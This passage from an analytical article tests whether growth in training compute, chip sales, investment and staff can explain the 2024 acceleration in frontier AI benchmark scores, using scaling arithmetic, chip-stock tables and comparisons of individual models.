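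|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4x to 5x | 3.3x | 4.3x, to July 2025 | No change found | Good that growth did not triple, poor on smaller changes |
| Nvidia computing power sold | 2.2x to 2.7x | about 6x | about 2.5x, all makers | Rose in 2023, fell back in 2024 | Good for the surge, poor for the rate before it |
| Capital spending of four hyperscalers | 1.3x | at most 1.1x | 1.7x | Start of 2024 | Good |
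| OpenAI's spending on compute | 2.2x | 4.0x a year over 2023 and 2024 | 2.4x in 2025 | Between 2022 and 2024 | Poor, since the 2022 figure is a forecast |
| Private investment in all AI companies | 1.5x until 2021 | 0.9x | 1.8x | 2024 | Moderate |
| Private investment in generative AI | 1.5x | about 9x | 2.6x | 2023 | Moderate for the date, poor for the size |
| Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 1.4x | 1.7x a year, 2023 to September 2025 | (same figure) | About 2023 | Poor |

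OpenAI's growth rate of 4.0x a year is calculated from its $416 million forecast for 2022 and the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent in 2024. The 4.3x a year for training runs is calculated from Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 4. Developers' installed computing power grew about 4x a year from the end of 2023, but it is not in the table because Epoch AI has no estimate for any earlier date.

Chip buying, hiring and fundraising for generative AI sped up in 2023, and the hyperscalers' budgets began growing faster a year later. Growth in training compute, the most direct input to a finished model, apparently did not speed up.

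### How fast training compute would have had to grow

If each doubling of training compute adds the same number of points, a model's score rises with the logarithm of compute:

score = *a* + *k* × ln(compute)

If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the score gains *k* × ln *g* points a year. Before the break in April 2024, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 8 points a year, and afterward about 15. With *k* unchanged, ln *g* has to rise in the same proportion:

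ln(*g* after) = (15 ÷ 8) × ln(*g* before)

If the growth factor before the break is 4.5x a year, its natural log is 1.504, and 1.875 × 1.504 = 2.82. The growth factor after the break is then e^2.82, or about 17x a year. *k* cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on how many points a doubling is worth.

The next table repeats the calculation for two other estimates of the speed-up. The first row uses the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval, the middle row uses the central estimate, and the last row uses the separate lines for reasoning and other models. The two right-hand columns start from the actual record in April 2024, Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

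| Speed-up in scores | Ratio | Compute growth required | Record by July 2025 (FLOP) | Record by September 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the interval | 1.3 | 7x a year | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 8 to 15 points a year | 1.9 | 17x a year | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 6 to 14 points a year | 2.3 | 33x a year | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁹ |

Grok 4, which held the record for training compute in July 2025, used about 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of 17x would have produced more than three times that amount, while growth of 7x would have produced close to it. The estimates up to 2025 therefore can't rule out training compute as the cause of a small speed-up.

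The figures in the 2026 column are harder to reach. The 100,000 Blackwell chips that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-6 Astra supply at most about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month. At that rate, they would need a year and a half to reach the figure in the first row and twelve years for the second. Another company may have trained a larger model without disclosing it, but nobody has reported a run of that size.

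No measured series for training or hardware comes near 17x a year, which means doubling every three months. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 4x to 6x a year and that the record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months. Even the chip surge reached only about 6x, for one year.

### Testing the rule

The calculation attributes all progress before 2024 to compute, although training methods were improving then too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two effects. It puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the method behind the ECI, and then compares models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in one generation share methods and data and differ mainly in compute.

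Within each generation, capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. The gain per unit of the natural logarithm, *k*, was 0.18 for the first Llama models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, averaging 0.168. On the same capability scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The ECI is scaled so that these models score 130 and 150, so one unit of capability equals about 24 ECI points, and each doubling of compute adds about 2.8 points. Compute growing 4.5x a year would add about 6 points a year.

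Ho and colleagues also estimated that better methods would add about 0.3 units a year (roughly 7 ECI points) with no increase in compute. The range is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 units. They found the same break in April 2024, with progress rising from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. If methods contributed the same amount before and after the break, compute alone had to supply the extra 0.337 units:

0.337 ÷ 0.168 ≈ 2.0, and e² ≈ 7.4

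Compute growth would then have to be 7.4 times as high, or about 33x a year instead of 4.5x. The requirement is 24x with the highest value of *k* and 75x with the lowest. Allowing for steady improvement in methods therefore raises the requirement above 17x.

A doubling of compute may also raise scores less near the frontier. In Epoch AI's scores from September 2026, Llama 3.1 gets 115.4 with 8 billion parameters, 125.5 with 70 billion and 129.0 with 405 billion. If Meta trained all three versions on the same amount of text, compute grew in proportion to size, and the score rose 3.2 points per doubling in the first step but only 1.4 in the second. The intervals around the two larger models' scores overlap, so the drop could be due to chance. But a lower return at the largest scale would raise the requirement again.

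The rule could fail in the other direction if new methods increased the gain from each doubling. Ho and colleagues note that algorithmic progress could change *k*, but they had too little data to test this. If *k* roughly doubled in 2024, steady growth in compute would have produced faster gains. Inputs would still account for much of the progress, but the new methods would have caused the speedup.

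The speed-up may also be smaller than the central estimate. Ho and colleagues ran their break detector on artificial scores with steady progress. The detector wrongly found a doubling of pace in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The real data gave a ratio of 1.95, just under their detection threshold. Other measures found a similar break, so the result is less likely to be entirely a false alarm, but a true ratio nearer 1.3 is plausible.

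### Shifting the 2023 chip surge forward

Chips sold in 2023 could affect benchmark scores only after buyers had installed them, then trained and tested new models. Epoch AI assumes three to six months between sale and use. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Training GPT-4 took about three months, and OpenAI released it seven months after training ended. The total delay is therefore roughly 10 to 16 months, or less if a developer skips most of the testing.

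The table moves the calendar year of the surge forward by three different delays.

| Delay | Scores speed up from | Effect of the surge ends | Fit with a break in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | July 2023 | June 2024 | Poor, because the record rose only about 1.5 points between GPT-4 and April 2024 |
| 12 months | January 2024 | December 2024 | Good, three months before the best-fitting date |
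| 18 months | July 2024 | June 2025 | Good, three months after the best-fitting date and just before the first reasoning models |

April 2024 is fifteen months after the surge began, midway between the twelve- and eighteen-month delays that fit. Twelve months is more realistic. But Nvidia sold about 40% of its 2023 computing power in the last quarter, and with a twelve-month delay those chips would have affected scores at the end of 2024. OpenAI's o1, which scored about 15 points above GPT-4 Turbo, came out that December.

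The surge easily passes this test, but so would almost anything else that sped up in 2023. Hiring and generative AI investment also sped up that year, whereas growth in the hyperscalers' capital spending did not speed up until 2024.

### Why progress kept its pace after the surge

Growth in chip sales fell from about 6x a year to about 2.5x during 2024, or from 2.6 doublings a year to 1.3. If the pace of benchmark gains depended on that growth rate, it would have roughly halved too. With a delay of 12 to 18 months, the slowdown would have appeared between early and late 2025.

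The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 166 in September 2026.

One explanation is that developers use the whole stock of chips, which grew far more evenly than sales did. The next table adds up the Nvidia chips added each year, using Epoch AI's installed-base estimates through 2021 and its sales estimates from 2022, and assumes that nobody retired any chips. The last column adjusts for the early estimates probably being too high.

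| End of year | Stock (thousand H100-equivalents) | Growth factor | Growth factor if the estimates up to 2021 are twice too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 335 | | |
| 2022 | 625 | 1.9x | 2.7x |
| 2023 | 1,725 | 2.8x | 3.4x |
| 2024 | 5,025 | 2.9x | 3.1x |

The world's stock from all makers then tripled in 2025. The stock therefore grew close to 3x a year for three successive years, even though sales growth more than halved. If scores depended on the stock, their gains should not have slowed before 2026. From then on, if sales keep growing 2.5x a year, growth in the stock should drift down toward 2.5x. That would slow gains in scores by about a sixth, from 14 points a year to perhaps 12, a change too small to detect within a few months.

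Developers also protected themselves from slower growth by taking a larger share of the chips, as OpenAI did in 2025.

If smoothing hides the end of the surge, it also limits how much the surge can have raised the pace, which makes it harder to attribute the break to the surge.

### Compute outside the final training run

Faster growth in developers' total compute could still have contributed to the benchmark gains, even with steady growth in the largest training runs, because most research compute goes to experiments that can produce better methods.

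Under the logarithmic rule, an input that drives the ECI would have to double 1.85 times as often as before to make the index rise 1.85 times as fast. This is much easier for inputs that were growing more slowly to begin with.

| Input | Before ChatGPT | After | Doublings a year before | Doublings a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 4.5x | 3.9x | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
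| Stock of Nvidia chips | 2.3x | 2.8x | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's spending on all compute | 2.2x | 3.4x | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's spending on research compute | 2.2x | 2.7x | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Staff of the three developers | 1.4x | 1.7x | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The chip row covers two periods, from the end of 2018 to the end of 2022 and from then to the end of 2024. Halving the early estimates raises both growth factors but leaves the ratio at 1.3. The staff ratio falls to 1.2 if the early count for DeepMind left out 1,000 people at Google Brain. OpenAI's spending on all compute includes the cost of serving customers, so the research row is the better guide to progress.

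If research compute alone determined the pace of progress, a ratio of 1.3 would account for about a third of the benchmark speed-up, since 0.3 is roughly a third of 0.85. The same ratio would account for all of the speed-up at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, but only a seventh at the high end.

The effect would probably also have been gradual. In Charles Jones's formula for research, the rate of progress depends on the current level of research input, so when that input starts growing faster, the rate doesn't jump immediately but rises over the following years. The speed-up would look more like a gentle curve than a sharp bend. Epoch AI fits a single break to the scores but acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous, so the scores don't rule out a gradual speed-up.

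A broader version of the argument is that growth over the whole period drew on resources built up before demand arrived, so supply could grow unusually fast for a while. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to chips for AI. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved to computers.

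The argument is plausible, but one of its numbers is probably wrong. Second Thoughts says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, which would take almost 5x a year. Epoch AI's estimates imply growth of roughly 60-fold to 120-fold by the end of 2025.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

One kind of compute, that used for reinforcement learning, did grow faster than 17x a year. Epoch AI cites a tenfold increase every four months, which amounts to 1,000x a year. This growth took little compute at first because reinforcement learning started at only about 1% of pretraining compute.

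Scores could therefore rise as if compute had grown enormously, while total training compute barely changed. The growth in reinforcement learning compute is a real increase in an input, but it adds substantially to the total once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about 10% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A slide from xAI implied that the figure for Grok 4, released three months later, was 100%, but Epoch AI assumed it was between 10% and 100%.

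If xAI's slide was right, at least one developer had run out of gains that needed little extra compute by the summer of 2025. Other developers may have reached that point later. Yet the ECI record kept rising at the same pace until at least September 2026. Either developers found more such gains, or their total training compute rose in 2026 by more than outsiders can see.

Computing per answer is another input that grew from a small base. A reasoning model improves its score by computing for longer on each question, and the developer pays for that computing every time the model runs. OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more computing per answer than the standard ones, set five of the 13 records on Epoch AI's line for reasoning models. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points above GPT-5.5, equal to about two and a half months of progress.

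Developers have also had more hardware suited to running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running them grew much faster than its peak computing power in the year to mid-2026. That increase is too recent to have caused the break in the benchmark trend, but it may have helped sustain the pace.

### Gains without more training compute

Comparing individual models gives the best evidence against explaining the benchmarks by inputs alone. The table compares each model with GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ECI score 126.2), using Epoch AI's compute estimates and its ECI scores from September 2026. The fourth column applies the 2.8 points per doubling from Ho and colleagues.

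| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Points that compute predicts | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 11.2 | 12.9 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 12.7 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 | 23.8 |

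Compute predicts most of the gains for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which developers improved mainly through larger pretraining runs. It predicts about an eighth of the gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a fifth for GPT-5, both reasoning models. GPT-5 scored 12 points above GPT-4.5 with roughly a third of the compute. Grok 4 used about eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored 3 points lower. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's CSET told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result" while rivals invested in better algorithms.

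Comparing closely related models separates the effect of reasoning methods more cleanly. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3, used 18% more compute than V3 and scored 6.6 points higher. The extra compute predicts only 0.7 of those points. In July 2025 Alibaba released two same-size versions of a Qwen3 model, one trained to reason and one to answer directly. The reasoning version scored 5.7 points higher. Both gaps are close to the jump of nearly 5 points that Epoch AI found between its two trend lines in September 2024.

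DeepSeek-V3 also fits the compute explanation poorly. It used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, which predicts a score 7 points lower, but it scored 7 points higher. If Epoch AI's estimate leaves nothing out, better methods and data added about 14 points over 21 months, or 8 a year, which is close to the 7 a year that Ho and colleagues estimate.

These comparisons explain the jump in 2024 better than the steeper climb after it. A method that adds 6 points once doesn't make the record rise faster every year. The continuing climb of 14 points a year needs a cause that kept growing, possibly reinforcement learning compute, longer answers or further improvements in method. Epoch AI notes that developers scaled up inference compute, made heavier use of reinforcement learning and began producing reasoning tokens within the same few months. Because these changes came so close together, the timing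 of the scores can't show how much each one contributed.

The date of the break is also a small problem for the methods explanation, because the best-fitting date is five months before the first reasoning models came out. The fitting method could account for that gap, and every model that raised the record in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues also found that a straight line fitted in early September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress only slightly.

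The discovery of new methods depends partly on the availability of chips. Developers learned to use reinforcement learning well by running many experiments, and the chips bought in 2023 may have helped them do so sooner, though nobody can say by how much. DeepSeek needed little compute to build R1, but it did so after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked.

### Figures that nobody has published

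Compute estimates for single models are weakest for the newest models, which matter most here. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5 runs from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so compute could account for between 0 and 9 points of GPT-5's 24-point gain over GPT-4. No comparable estimates cover the record-setting models of 2026.

Developers also don't publish how much of a model's compute went to reinforcement learning, or how much compute the model used to get each benchmark score. Yearly figures for either would show whether the burst from a small base happened and whether it has ended.

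It is also unclear how much each doubling of compute raises the scores of today's largest models. The Llama estimates come from models without reasoning training, made by a developer that was never far ahead. A leading developer could settle the question by publishing the scores and compute for several sizes of one model, all trained with the same methods.

The most useful missing figure is what developers spent on research compute before ChatGPT. OpenAI's ratio of 1.3 depends on a forecast of $416 million for 2022. If OpenAI spent $300 million on research compute that year, the ratio rises to 1.5, and research compute could explain about 60% of the central estimate of the speed-up. If it spent $600 million, growth was the same before and after, and research compute explains none of the speed-up.
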